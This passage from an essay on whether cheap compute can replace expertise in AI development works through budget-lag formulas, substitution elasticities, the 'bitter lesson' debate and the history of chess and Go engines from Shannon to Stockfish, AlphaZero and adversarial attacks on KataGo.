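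That stage can make a large difference. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. On a similar index from Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. So two developers could converge on loss while one pulled far ahead in capability. Gundlach and colleagues had already said they were uncertain whether their model would hold once developers trained AI on more than a fixed body of human text.

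Better post-training may also help followers. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capability rises about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. A developer who can't afford to lower its loss can therefore still improve a good deal. The indexes show no sign of a general ceiling so far, which favours the leaders, but a rising frontier alone doesn't show how far behind the small developers are.

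### What a short lag implies

How far behind a follower is can be a clue to how much it spent. Suppose the cost of a fixed capability falls *r*-fold a year and the leader's budget grows *g*-fold a year. A follower with a lag of *L* years is matching a model on which the leader spent g^L times less than it spends now. Since then, the cost of that model has fallen by a further factor of r^L. The follower's budget can therefore be smaller than the leader's by a factor of

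(r × g)^L.

If *r* = 10 and *g* = 3.5, for example, a follower needs about 30% of the leader's budget to stay four months behind. A follower with 1% of the leader's budget should be about 1.3 years behind. Nobody knows *r* well, so the table also gives results for slower and faster progress.

| r | Budget ratio at a four-month lag | Budget ratio at a one-year lag | Lag with a budget 100 times smaller |
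| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 2.0 years |
| 10 | 3.3 | 35 | 1.3 years |
| 50 | 5.6 | 175 | 0.9 years |

Even with 50-fold progress, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's money should be most of a year behind. The best open-weight models have trailed by only a few months, so their developers are probably either rich or getting help that the formula leaves out, such as copying from a stronger model. Neither would be an example of a small project reaching the frontier because of cheap compute.

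The formula can underestimate or overestimate the follower's budget. It assumes the follower's methods are as good as the leader's. If they are three times less efficient, a follower four months behind spends about as much as the leader. Observers also measure lags between release dates. If the leader holds its model back for six months longer than the follower does, a measured lag of four months is really a lag of ten, and the follower's budget could be about 19 times smaller than the leader's.

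The formula also gives the lag only at a single moment. If the follower's budget stays fixed while the leader's grows 3.5-fold a year, the lag lengthens by about four months every year.

### Whether cheaper training raises spending

Epoch AI argues that better algorithms lead developers to spend more on compute, whereas this section has so far assumed that the leader's budget grows independently of efficiency. Epoch AI made the argument in response to DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, when many commentators expected efficient training to reduce demand for chips.

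Some people answered those commentators with the Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient use of a resource can increase total consumption of it. Epoch AI considers this a weak argument, because in modern energy markets efficiency usually does reduce consumption. What matters is the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else people buy, including human labour. If this elasticity is *σ* and stays constant, a change in the price of AI changes spending on AI, relative to other spending, by a factor of

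(new price ÷ old price)^(1 − σ).

If the price falls tenfold, relative spending on AI roughly triples when σ = 1.5 and falls by about two thirds when σ = 0.5.

There are two reasons to expect a value above one. A more efficient method makes the largest training runs more worthwhile because each produces a better model, and cheaper AI can take over work that people used to do. The first reason doesn't apply to every saving. Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek's new methods should improve even the largest runs, while distillation mostly widens access to existing capabilities.

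The main evidence is that compute spending rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved rapidly. This shows that efficiency doesn't always reduce spending, but it doesn't prove that efficiency caused the rise. Investors may have spent more because they expected AI to become valuable, and some of their money paid for the research that made training more efficient.

If the argument is right, though, the improvement that lets a follower afford last year's model also gives the leader a reason to spend more on the next one. The history of computers suggests that this incentive could weaken. Computers grew from a negligible share of the US economy in 1959 to about 1 percent in 2000, as they became enormously cheaper. Their share then fell even as prices kept dropping, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer had one. If demand for AI levels off similarly, leaders will lose much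 of their reason to keep raising their budgets. But if AI can replace workers across most of the economy, Epoch AI expects spending on compute to keep rising, potentially to about 100 times its present share of the economy.

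## How compute can stand in for knowledge

A developer with more compute can often manage with less expertise by running a cruder method at a larger scale. Compute has replaced a great deal of domain theory this way in chess, speech recognition and computer vision. But a developer with more compute has more reason to want engineering knowledge, because the most valuable training methods found so far save more compute in larger runs.

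### Search, learning and mass trial

Search is the oldest way of using compute in place of knowledge. A chess program looks ahead through the possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. In an example from Thompson, Ge and Manso's *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), each player always has ten possible moves, so the program has to score 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six ahead. If a knight gets trapped on the sixth move, the deeper search will detect this even if nobody has written a rule about trapped knights. Programmers still have to decide how to score a position, but a deeper search can partly make up for crude scoring.

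Learning from data replaces rules that experts used to write by hand. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Entrants using hidden Markov models, a statistical method that needed far more computation, beat entrants that built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. The neural networks that later became dominant in the field contain even less human knowledge of speech and learn from much larger collections of recordings.

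Developers can also choose changes to a system by mass trial. They try many versions, measure each one, and keep whatever scores best, whether or not anyone can explain why. Mass trial replaces theory about training, while search and learning mostly replace theory about the domain. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the field's progress to this loop, in which researchers optimize the same scores they use to judge a system, so performance can improve without a mature scientific theory. Medicine can't work this way because there are practical and ethical limits on testing with patients.

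Even a highly automated system for mass trial and error used a lot of existing knowledge. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025) describes a system that proposed and tested 1,773 neural network designs. A language model traced 51.7 percent of the ideas in them to the human research literature and 38.2 percent to the system's analysis of its own earlier experiments, which leaves about a tenth as original. Among the 105 best designs, the share from experiments was higher, at 44.8 percent, but the literature supplied almost half. These figures are rough because a language model's classification of where an idea came from is hard to check.

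Letting language models compute for longer before answering also failed to improve their predictions of how small training experiments would turn out in *ArchitectureIQ* (2026). The best models beat human experts, but they often gave the same answer after a change to the data that should have reversed it. The researchers concluded that the models lacked reliable principles of training. The experiments were short and used artificial data, so they may not represent large training runs.

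### The bitter lesson and the reply to it

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that methods that make good use of computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. He attributed this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers usually plan as if their computing power were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But much more computing power becomes available soon after a typical research project ends.

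Sutton gave two reasons why researchers who had built their own knowledge into their systems later fell behind. They had spent time on this that they could have spent on methods that scale. It had also made their systems more complicated, which made it harder to use the new computing power. In chess, most researchers had tried to capture human understanding, and they were dismayed when deep search on special hardware beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later.

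Sutton thought researchers should stop building theories of a domain into their systems. He called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and wanted systems to discover this complexity for themselves. He did not discuss how this would affect a developer's knowledge of the trained model. Hand-written rules partly explain what a system does, and a developer who leaves the rules to training loses that explanation.

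Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied to Sutton within a week. He pointed to convolutional neural networks, which had been one of deep learning's most celebrated successes at labelling images. Such a network applies the same small filter at every point of an image, because its designers knew that an object can appear anywhere in it. Without this design, a network would have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each part of the image, which would take more examples and compute. TechTalks' *The real “Bitter Lesson” of artificial intelligence* (2022) makes the more general argument that Sutton's examples of brute force were themselves products of human ingenuity.

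Sutton had already acknowledged that modern vision networks use convolution and certain invariances, so he and Brooks differ over how much this matters. Convolution contains some domain theory, but very little compared with the hand-written descriptions of edges and shapes that it replaced, and the same design works for cats, tumours and road signs. Sutton is therefore right that compute and data replaced most of the domain theory in these fields, but Brooks's reply shows that somebody still had to find a method that could use the compute.

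According to Thompson and colleagues, Go programs improved significantly in 2006 with the introduction of Monte Carlo tree search, which judges moves by sampling possible continuations. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used at least 7,500 times as much computing power as the chess computer that beat Kasparov. AlphaGo needed the better search method as well as the computing power that Sutton's account emphasizes.

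### Indifference curves

If compute and knowledge can replace each other, the rate at which they do so matters. Grace (2015), in *How AI timelines are estimated*, showed why with her indifference curves, or lines of equal performance. She compared two Go programs. MoGo, one of the best of its time, reached a certain playing strength with enough hardware for 64 simulations. FatMan, a weak program, reached the same strength with enough for 1,024. Each of FatMan's simulations probably took less computation, so the difference in hardware was probably less than 16-fold.

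How much cheap compute helps developers who understand little depends on the shape of the curve. If a little extra hardware makes up for a lot of missing sophistication, a developer with poor software can match one with good software by buying slightly more compute, so cheap compute helps a great deal. If a little sophistication is instead worth a huge amount of hardware, falling chip prices barely help. Grace knew of no strong evidence either way, and the only data she had seen covered parts of chess and Go.

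Two months later, Grace (2015) described two extremes for human-level AI. The brain might use simple methods that anyone with enough hardware could soon copy, or it might rely on insights that would take "unimaginable warehouses of hardware" to replace. One estimate of the brain's computation implied that matching it cost about $3 an hour in 2015. Human-level AI did not exist then, so either the estimate was too low or hardware was not nearly enough. Other estimates put the price as high as $1 trillion an hour, so the absence of human-level AI ruled out very little.

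*Research topic*, from AI Impacts, where Grace worked, proposed testing this directly by giving modern computers to people who know only the methods of the 1970s or 1980s and seeing how far they get. Students might be suitable subjects if their education was "incomplete in the right ways." The group also listed reasons the curves might mislead, including that a "level" of software may be impossible to measure and that performance may depend heavily on the available training data.

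### A worked example

A production function turns the curves into a formula. Let *C* be the compute a developer buys and *U* the understanding, which the developer buys by paying researchers and engineers. *U* covers domain theory and engineering knowledge. It leaves out knowledge of the trained model, because a developer can build a model without it. If compute and understanding have equal weight, a simple choice is

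capability = √(C × U).

A developer then gets the same capability from 4 units each of compute and understanding as from 16 units of compute and 1 of understanding. The elasticity of substitution in this formula is 1. The cheapest way to reach any capability is to spend half the money on compute and half on understanding, whatever their prices.

Suppose compute and knowledge each cost $1 a unit. A developer with $100 buys 50 units of each and gets a capability of 50. Then the price of compute falls to $0.10 a unit.

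A follower that only wants to reach a capability of 50 now buys 158 units of compute and 15.8 units of understanding, for about $32 in total. It buys less understanding than before by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. A leader that keeps spending $100 buys 500 units of compute and still buys 50 units of understanding, so its capability rises to 158.

The follower's result depends on the assumption of equal weights, but the leader buys as much understanding as before whatever the weights are. If compute's weight is *a* and understanding's is 1 − *a*, the amount of understanding the follower buys falls by a factor of 10^*a*, which is 1.6 when *a* is 0.2 and 6.3 when *a* is 0.8.

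The leader's result does depend on the elasticity. A more general formula is

capability = (½C^ρ + ½U^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where the elasticity is σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). The earlier formula is the limit as ρ approaches 0. After the tenfold fall in price, a developer with a fixed budget spends this share of it on understanding:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(σ − 1)).

The table gives the units of understanding that each developer buys. Both bought 50 before the price fell.

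| Elasticity | Follower (fixed capability) | Leader (fixed budget) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 76 |
| 1 | 16 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 24 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 |

When the elasticity is below 1, extra compute is of limited use without extra understanding, so the leader spends some of the savings on researchers. When it is above 1, the leader spends less on researchers because compute can do their work for less money. The follower buys less understanding at every elasticity above zero.

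Real leaders do not have fixed budgets. If a leader's budget grows 3.5-fold in a year while chips deliver 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, the leader buys almost three times as much understanding, even with an elasticity of 2. The example therefore gives little reason to expect that leaders will know less in total, but they may still know less relative to what their systems can do. With an elasticity of 1, understanding per unit of capability falls by a factor of 3.2 for both the leader and the follower in the example.

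The formula also assumes that every developer has to buy each unit of understanding. But a follower can read a published method for almost nothing, so it may know more than its spending suggests.

### What decades of data can show

Thompson and colleagues collected the best data on how performance has risen with compute. They covered five fields and fitted a line to each:

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power).

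Here *b* is the gain that goes with ten times as much computing power.

The chess data run from 1957 to 2019. The ratings came from games between computers and people until 2006, and from the World Computer Chess Championship after that. The Go analysis starts in 1990 because few earlier developers recorded their computing power. The weather analysis compares temperature forecasts by NOAA, the US weather agency, with the capacity of its computers.

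The protein data come from CASP, a contest in predicting protein shapes that scores each prediction from 0 to 100. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers and could work out the compute for only five. For oil exploration, they used BP's exploratory offshore wells and removed a time trend, because oil gets harder to find as companies drill the easy sites. They had meant to include three other oil companies, but left out two because they had too little data and the third because they did not trust its figures.

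| Field | Observations | Gain with 10 times the compute | Variation explained | Gain when comparing changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% | 93 points (not significant) |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% | 209 points |
| Three-day forecast | 22 | error down 0.33°F | 94% | error down 0.21°F |
| Protein structure | 5 | 6.7 points | 87% | 7.5 points |
| Oil drilling (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% | 22 percentage points |

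Elo points measure playing strength, and a player who leads by 242 points can expect to score about 80 percent against the weaker player. For weather forecasts four to seven days ahead, the gain was similar to that for three-day forecasts, and compute explained 73 to 92 percent of the variation. Across all the fields, compute explained 49 to 94 percent of the variation.

Each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much compute as the last. NOAA would need about a thousand times as much computing power to reduce the error of a three-day forecast by one degree.

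"Explained" is meant only in the statistical sense here. Performance and computing power both rose for decades, and two quantities that rise together will be correlated even if neither affects the other. To check for this, Thompson and colleagues compared changes in performance between consecutive observations with changes in computing power. The last column of the table shows that the gain in chess fell to 93 points and was no longer statistically significant, and that for weather only the three-day forecasts still showed a clear effect. The test is strict, because programmers may need years to make full use of new hardware.

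Thompson and colleagues based their case for causation mainly on other evidence. NOAA runs experiments that give a forecasting model more time than it would have in daily use, to see whether a faster computer would improve the forecast. The owners of these systems also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computing power, which they would have been unlikely to do if it made no difference. Both points are convincing evidence that compute helps, but they do not show how much it replaced knowledge.

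New methods usually arrived along with new hardware, and when a better algorithm appears in the same year as a faster computer, the regression attributes the gains from both to the computer. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this when they credit half or more of the improvement to computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it." An older study by Grace, which *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes, found that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware in chess, Go and several other fields. Algorithms would then account for between a third and a half of the total, compared with the 12 percent of variation in chess that Thompson and colleagues leave for everything except compute. But Grace's estimates took a lot of judgment, and she regarded them as optimistic.

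One of the study's own checks separates the effect of more computation from that of better methods. The developers of Rosetta@home, a protein project that runs on volunteers' computers, ran the same method with increasing amounts of computation. On the hardest proteins, ten times the computation raised the score by 0.3 points out of 100 according to the regression results, or by 3 percent according to the accompanying text. Either figure is well below the 6.7 points found by comparing different programs, so much of that 6.7-point difference probably came from better methods.

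The study also does not measure understanding. Thompson and colleagues assumed that labour changed little, and noted that NOAA's staff fell from nearly 13,000 in 1997 to 11,000 in 2015. The number of employees is a poor measure of how much they knew. Thompson and colleagues also assumed an elasticity of 1 in their theoretical model, so their results cannot show whether the true value is higher or lower.

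Their cost figures do illustrate the difference between pursuing a new capability and repeating an old one. Spending on chess hardware rose until the matches with Kasparov in 1996 and 1997, then fell as developers chose cheaper systems.

### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Researchers can learn about the elasticity by testing the same method at several scales. They measure the value of a better method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute that the old method needs for a given result divided by the compute that the new one needs. In the formula above, an elasticity of 1 means that extra understanding is worth the same multiple of compute at every scale. If the elasticity is higher, the multiple shrinks as compute grows, because compute can replace the extra understanding, and if it is lower, the multiple grows.

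*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that the transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues also removed newer components from a small transformer, first one at a time and then together, to measure how much compute each had saved. Most had saved less than half the compute. All the changes together, including the move from the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the separate gains would predict 21.7-fold. The components added since 2017 seemed to help about equally at every scale.

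They then extrapolated to 2023 computing budgets and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. The transformer contributed 352-fold and a better balance between model size and data contributed 3.7-fold. Together, the two made up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

The balance between model size and data shows how engineering knowledge can become more valuable as compute grows. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with more compute to put most of it into larger models and relatively little into more data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow equally. The 2020 estimate was wrong partly because it relied on small models. Following it would have wasted almost no compute on a small run, but almost three quarters of the compute at 2023 budgets.

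These estimates are quite uncertain. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, and their total is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier 22,000-fold estimate they were trying to explain.

The usual way of modelling AI progress may need to change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that economists normally multiply the quality of algorithms by the amount of training compute, which makes a better algorithm equally useful at every scale. The paper considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. Beyond that point, further improvements add nothing until the developer gets more chips. This resembles zero elasticity of substitution, where a developer needs both inputs and neither can replace the other.

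A second group, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), reached a similar conclusion in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, mostly from published results. They separated improvements that help at any scale from those that help mainly with a lot of compute. In the transformer's original translation tests, the best earlier English-to-French system took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train and the smaller transformer took 3.3 × 10^18, a gain of about 23-fold. For a larger transformer and its closest rival, the gain was about 52-fold.

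The paper's own experiments give weaker support. On small language models, three improvements that should help at any scale together gave a 3.5-fold gain. The improvements expected to need scale made the smaller models worse and only matched the older methods as the models grew. That fits the theory, but the models were too small to show the large gains it predicts.

In the discussion *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), one of the researchers, attributes perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gains to ideas that depend on scale, and calls hardware and algorithms complements. He argues that developers with little compute may not recognize the best ideas. For example, multi-query attention, a method that saves memory, showed little benefit in 2019 in tests mainly on small models that had memory to spare. It became important once models were much larger.

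Tom Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few developers can afford the largest runs. Josephson agreed that this was a fair point, but replied that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may use hundreds of H100s, far more than most independent researchers can get.

This evidence suggests that the elasticity of substitution between compute and engineering knowledge is below 1, at least for the largest language models. Cheaper compute would then give leaders a reason to spend more on learning how to train models well, even as it lets them do without a theory of language. The situation is different for followers, who can use published methods such as the transformer without paying for the experiments behind them.

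## Chess engines: strength first, explanation later

Programmers have used compute in place of chess knowledge since the 1950s, and few fields have such a long record of doing this. The chess knowledge that people write into the best chess programs, or engines, has shrunk to little more than the rules, while engineering knowledge has kept growing. People began to understand the trained models last, several years after engines had become much stronger than any human.

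### Shannon's two strategies

Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, set out the design that engines followed for the next half century. The program scores the positions at the end of its search with a rule called an evaluation function. In his example, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. A weak pawn subtracts half a point, and each available move adds a tenth of a point. The program then works backward to its best first move, assuming it will choose the highest score on its own turns and its opponent will choose the lowest.

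A "type A" program examines every sequence of moves to a fixed depth. A "type B" program skips moves that look pointless, and scores a position only when it is quiet, with no captures pending. Shannon expected type A to be slow and weak. A position has about 30 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side means scoring roughly a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes even at a million positions a second. Human masters are far more selective. One master in an experiment by Adriaan de Groot considered 44 positions before choosing a move.

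A discovery of the late 1950s, alpha-beta pruning, made type A much faster. Once the program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies to that move, and its final choice stays exactly the same. With *W* legal moves in each position and a search *D* half-moves deep, where *D* is even, the full search scores W^D positions. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, gives the smallest number that pruning can achieve, which for an even depth is

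2 × W^(D/2) − 1.

When each position has 30 possible moves and the program searches six half-moves ahead, pruning can reduce the number of positions it examines from 729 million to 53,999. At Shannon's speed, that cuts the search from 12 minutes to a twentieth of a second. The program gets the full saving only if it examines the best moves first, and it saves nothing if it examines the worst ones first. Pruning is engineering knowledge, and it works equally well in other two-player games.

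Attempts to imitate expert thinking did badly by comparison. Mikhail Botvinnik, an engineer who was world champion for most of 1948 to 1963, led a team that built Pioneer, which used general principles of chess to restrict its search. *The Adventure of Chess Programming (Part 2)* (Friedel, 2019) describes it as far weaker than Kaissa, a brute-force Soviet program that won the first world computer championship in 1974. Botvinnik's team also lacked computing power, so the comparison was not a fair test of his ideas. Better evidence came from the 1980 championship, where Belle, which searched deeply, tied with Chaos, which examined only selected moves, and then won the playoff convincingly. Marsland called this perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge.

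Ensmenger, in a history of computer chess in *Social Studies of Science*, points out that only the evaluation function required much chess ability from the programmer; the rest was mechanical. By the later 1970s, programmers had almost completely abandoned type B programs, which searched only selected moves. In 1976, Peter Jennings fitted a chess program into 1,024 bytes of memory, and versions of it for home computers sold more than 50,000 copies.

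The winners still needed good designs as well as fast machines. In 1982, Belle, a $17,000 machine, beat a program running on a $10 million supercomputer, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories had built Belle with special circuits for generating moves and scoring positions. Successful engines also kept half of Shannon's type B, because they followed captures until a position was quiet. In an early measurement, this was worth as much as searching four half-moves deeper. It multiplied the number of positions searched by only two to four, while four more half-moves could multiply it by a thousand.

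### Deep Blue's chess knowledge

In 1996, IBM's Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov. The score was level after four games, but Kasparov then worked out the machine's weaknesses and won the last two easily. Hsu, who designed the machine's chips, concluded in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that speed alone had not been enough. For the 1997 rematch, his team put as much chess knowledge onto the chips as possible and made speed the second priority. More work on the software could have made the machine two to four times faster, but the team spent that time on chess knowledge instead.

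The 1997 machine used 480 of these chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions for each position. Deep Blue normally looked about 12 half-moves ahead, but it followed forcing moves, which leave the opponent few replies, to a depth of about 40. Shannon had recommended this deeper search of forcing moves for type B programs, so Deep Blue was partly selective, although it is the best-known example of brute force.

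Each chip scored positions by many features, and the team could change each feature's weight in software, as they did between games in 1997. Hsu wrote that he therefore "didn't need to know how to play chess well", as long as he knew whether a feature mattered. Some of the necessary knowledge was not in chess books, because it was meant to correct odd behaviour that human players never show.

Deep Blue is weaker evidence that compute replaces domain theory than its reputation suggests. Its hardware let engineers beat a player whose understanding of chess they could not match, but when the hardware fell short, they added chess knowledge to the system.

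The match taught other researchers little. IBM dismantled the machine immediately afterwards and, as Ensmenger notes, never revealed its internal workings to their satisfaction. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, complained that the field had acted like geneticists who spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies.

### Kasparov's level on a home computer

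Better methods could have replaced almost all of Deep Blue's hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) tested Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine with a handwritten evaluation function, in thousands of games against slowed-down copies of itself and older engines. The paper then matched each speed to old processors. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at roughly the speed of a 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor introduced in 1994.

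*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) revised this date a year later, replacing general processor speed ratings with measurements of how fast Stockfish ran on those processors. It estimated that Stockfish could have played at Kasparov's level on a good home computer from 1997, which the experimenter thought was closer to reality. But its benchmarks also fit an earlier date. Stockfish had to examine between 68,000 and 137,000 positions per move to play at Kasparov's level. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 examined 6,200 a second, so it would have needed 11 to 22 seconds per move, well within the roughly three minutes allowed in the games against Kasparov.

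The exact year matters little for the comparison with Deep Blue, which examined nearly 40 billion positions per move, about 300,000 times as many as Stockfish 8 needed. Engines count positions differently, and ratings from games between engines may not apply exactly to games against people, but neither problem is likely to explain such a large difference.

But nobody had those methods in 1997, and Stockfish's developers later used a great deal of cheap compute to find and test them. Home computers running then-current engines only reached Kasparov's level around 2006. So the experiment shows how much hardware the missing knowledge could have replaced, but not that IBM could have acquired that knowledge for less than it spent on chips.

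Hardware was a much poorer substitute for the newer methods. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) reports that Rebel 6.0, an engine rated 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, lost all 1,000 games of a match against a recent Stockfish when both ran on modern hardware.

Measurements of Stockfish 8 at different speeds suggest one reason. The last column of the table shows how many rating points the engine gained when it examined twice as many positions.

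| Positions per move | Rating | Gain from doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |
| 68,300 | 2802 | 175 |
| 546,100 | 3097 | 108 |
| 1,092,300 | 3205 | 35 |
| 8,738,200 | 3288 | 14 |

The gains do not shrink smoothly, and another engine, Houdini 3, kept gaining strongly up to about four times as many positions per move. But the last figure is far below the long-run average, which is 242 points for ten times the compute, or 73 points per doubling, and includes the effect of better methods. For a fixed method, extra compute eventually adds very little strength, and the developer needs a new idea to improve the engine much further.

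### How volunteers test Stockfish

Stockfish is a free engine that volunteers write and test. A developer who wants to change the program submits the new version to Fishtest, a system that sends test games to computers lent by other volunteers. The new version plays the current one in pairs of games, with the colours swapped for the second game. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes the statistical test, which in simplified form keeps a running total of the evidence:

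evidence = log(probability of the results if the change helps ÷ probability of the results if it does not).

The games stop when this number crosses an upper limit, which means the change passes, or a lower limit, which means it fails. If the testers accept a 5 percent risk of either kind of mistake, the limits are about +2.94 and −2.94. A very good or very bad change reaches a limit quickly, so this method takes fewer games than a test of fixed length. Scoring games in pairs saves more games, because a pair has five possible results instead of the three for a single game.

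The Stockfish team tests a grandmaster's suggestion the same way as a programmer's unexplained guess, by mass trial. Between 2016 and 2021, the team measured gains of about 80 rating points a year. These volunteers spend little of their own money, but by version 16 they could run tests on tens of thousands of processor cores.

Until 2020, people still wrote Stockfish's evaluation function by hand from chess concepts and tuned it with Fishtest. Anyone who knew the program could read its rules. But Shannon had already seen that the designer of such a program can work out its move in any position in principle, but doesn't have the time in practice.

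### AlphaZero, Leela and the end of handwritten evaluation

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced AlphaZero in 2017 and gave it only the rules of chess. Its neural network estimates which moves look promising in a position and who is likely to win. A search uses both estimates to choose a move. AlphaZero played against itself, and training adjusted the network to predict the results of those games and how the search ranked the moves. The improved network then guided a better search in the next games. Compared with earlier engines, AlphaZero spends more of its computation on judging each position and less on searching deeply.

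This design needed almost no chess theory, but DeepMind had to know how to make such training work, and it used thousands of specialized chips to generate the games. Volunteers without DeepMind's budget or program then reproduced AlphaZero from the company's published description. Their engine, Leela Chess Zero, learned from games played on donated computers.

Stockfish adopted a neural evaluation function in 2020. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the design came from engines for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The engineering carried over even though few rules about good chess apply to shogi. The network was trained on the scores that a moderately deep search had given to millions of positions, so it learned to estimate those scores without searching. A typical move changes only a small part of the board, so the engine updates only part of its calculation each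 time and can run quickly on an ordinary processor. The first version was more than 80 rating points stronger than the handwritten evaluation.

Stockfish's developers then turned to Leela for training data, and Stockfish 18 can use more than 100 billion positions that Leela has evaluated. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and here it is done openly, with the cooperation of Leela's developers. A little domain theory has also come back, since the input to recent Stockfish networks includes information about threats between pieces.

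### Explaining AlphaZero's play

Researchers took four years to show in detail that AlphaZero had learned concepts that human players use. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath and colleagues used a method called probing. They recorded the numbers inside the network as it processed chess positions, then tested whether a simple regression on those numbers could predict the value of a human concept. If the regression predicts accurately, the network contains that information in some form.

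Many human concepts were predictable after training, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. Applying the same method to earlier stages of training showed that many of these concepts became predictable around the time AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly.

A successful probe does not prove that the network uses a concept to choose its moves. Researchers who search for human concepts also can't find the concepts that people lack, and those may be why AlphaZero plays better than people do. McGrath and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether people could learn anything new from AlphaZero.

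Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), tried to answer that question. They first found that AlphaZero's games contained features missing from human games. They then extracted concepts from the network without naming them in advance, using earlier versions of AlphaZero to help pick out complex positions. After studying examples of these concepts, four of the world's top grandmasters did better at solving positions that involved them.

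This is good evidence that people can learn some of the concepts AlphaZero uses, but four players are too few to show how much people can learn, or how easily less skilled players could learn it. Schut and colleagues found only some of the possible concepts, and one plan in a game can combine several. AlphaZero's purpose also differs from a human player's. It judges a position as if both sides will play perfectly, while a human player can choose a move that is hard for a human opponent to answer.

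Both studies used copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training. DeepMind had not released these copies, so outsiders could play against a similar engine but couldn't repeat the work on AlphaZero itself. Neither study aimed to predict where the program would fail, which is also part of understanding a trained model.

### Weaknesses that strength hid

Researchers found such failures in Go, where the best programs learn in much the same way as AlphaZero. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games without playing Go well. It led KataGo into serious mistakes, most reliably by getting it to misjudge a ring-shaped group of stones. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training,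 and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

KataGo had learned mainly from games against itself, in which neither side played this way. Its wins over strong opponents were therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle such positions, just as the test photographs in the tank story couldn't reveal a flaw they shared with the training photographs.

Defending KataGo was harder than attacking it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training the program on hand-built positions that showed the weakness, training it against a series of new attackers, and replacing its network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against it. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring-shaped formation.

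Programs with handwritten evaluation had exploitable weaknesses too. In 1984, the chess master David Levy beat Cray Blitz 4–0 by exploiting weaknesses typical of computers, even though the program was about as strong as he was. But Hsu's team could identify a gap in Deep Blue's knowledge and change a weight before the next game, whereas Tseng and colleagues could only retrain the network and attack it again to see whether the weakness had gone. The fault was difficult to repair because they knew little about how the trained model worked, though compute did help them find it, since the attacker was itself a trained program.

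### Why newcomers could reach the top

Volunteers still lead computer chess. Their engine Stockfish 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 points on version 18 and consistently takes first place in engine championships. This fits the claim that cheap compute lets newcomers reach the frontier with little domain theory. But the volunteers also had very little competition from richer developers. IBM dismantled Deep Blue, and DeepMind moved on to other problems. Doubling the compute adds few points to a top engine, and an engine slightly better than a free one wouldn't make much money. With frontier language models, by contrast, the richest developers have kept raising their budgets.

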